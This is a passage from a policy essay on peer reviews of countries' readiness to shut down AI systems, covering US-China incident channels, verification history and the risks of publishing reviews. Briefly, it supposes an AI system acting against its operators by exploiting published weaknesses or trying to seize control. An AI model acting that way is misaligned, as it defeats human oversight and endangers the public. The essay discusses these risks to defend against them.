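The summary would also give the date, the scope, the measured times and whether the host passed. Details of an unrepaired weakness would at first go only to the host, then to the other pilot governments after 90 days or once the host had fixed it. On the return visit, reviewers would repeat the step that had gone worst. The result would expire after a year.

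### What rival powers could accept

The United States and China have taken some small steps in this direction. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one calls AI "SI", for super intelligence.

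In mid-November, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work. In the same week, the United States moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

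The American and Chinese governments are unlikely to let each other's experts into their data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the general antagonism between them, China's objections to US chip controls and American fears of espionage as obstacles to cooperation. According to the same paper, Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, seismographs and intelligence. By 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union had found new ways to verify missiles, which Harack and colleagues say helped make the treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. Governments can come to accept closer checks, but in that case it took well over a decade.

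Experts told the Straits Times in September that the United States and China could cooperate on shared vulnerabilities, such as cybersecurity, and on crisis management (Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The incident channel would be a good place to start. Each side could send the other a few test alerts a year, at times it chose, and record how long an authorised official took to reply. Nobody would have to travel or reveal a secret, and both sides would get the same kind of evidence about each other. The test would cover only the first step of an emergency response, but a nine-hour delay in replying would still be important for the other government to know about.

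Rivals could also review a third country together, as Chinese and American experts did when both took part in the French biological review. They would learn each other's methods and might agree on what a good shutdown test looks like, without either government having to host a review.

### Could a review create danger?

A report that lists a country's weaknesses would help anyone planning to exploit them, possibly including an AI system acting against its operators, if it could read the report. Withholding the details until the host has fixed the problem reduces this risk, but some gaps take years to close. A government with too few doctors and paper records can't fix the shortage in 90 days, or hide it for long. For gaps like these, the published summary should name the type of weakness but not the hospitals affected.

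Revealing strengths may well make a country safer. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they know society can cope. He also thinks that visible resilience could deter an AI system from trying to seize control, because the system would be less certain of succeeding. The second claim is speculative, since nobody knows how such a system would judge its chances.

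Rivals might see the same strengths as a threat. During the Cold War, some strategists worried that a country with enough bomb shelters would be more willing to start a war. Similarly, a state that could run its economy without AI might have less to fear from a conflict in which each side attacked the other's data centres. A hospital that can work on paper for four hours is unlikely to alarm anyone, but a nationwide exercise in disconnecting from foreign networks might, so it would be sensible to tell other governments about it in advance.

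A more ordinary danger is that people will trust a pass too readily. A government that trusts its off switch might allow riskier systems, and its neighbours might spend less on their own defences. In the worked example, that trust would be misplaced for about one in four of the states that passed an ordinary review.

The shutdown mechanism also needs protection. If one message can make a provider cut off a model that hospitals use, an attacker could forge it. Baker and colleagues recommend that when a verification tool can also enforce the rules, several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. The same precaution makes sense here. Reviewers could check it during the test by sending the provider a false order and seeing whether anyone calls back before obeying.
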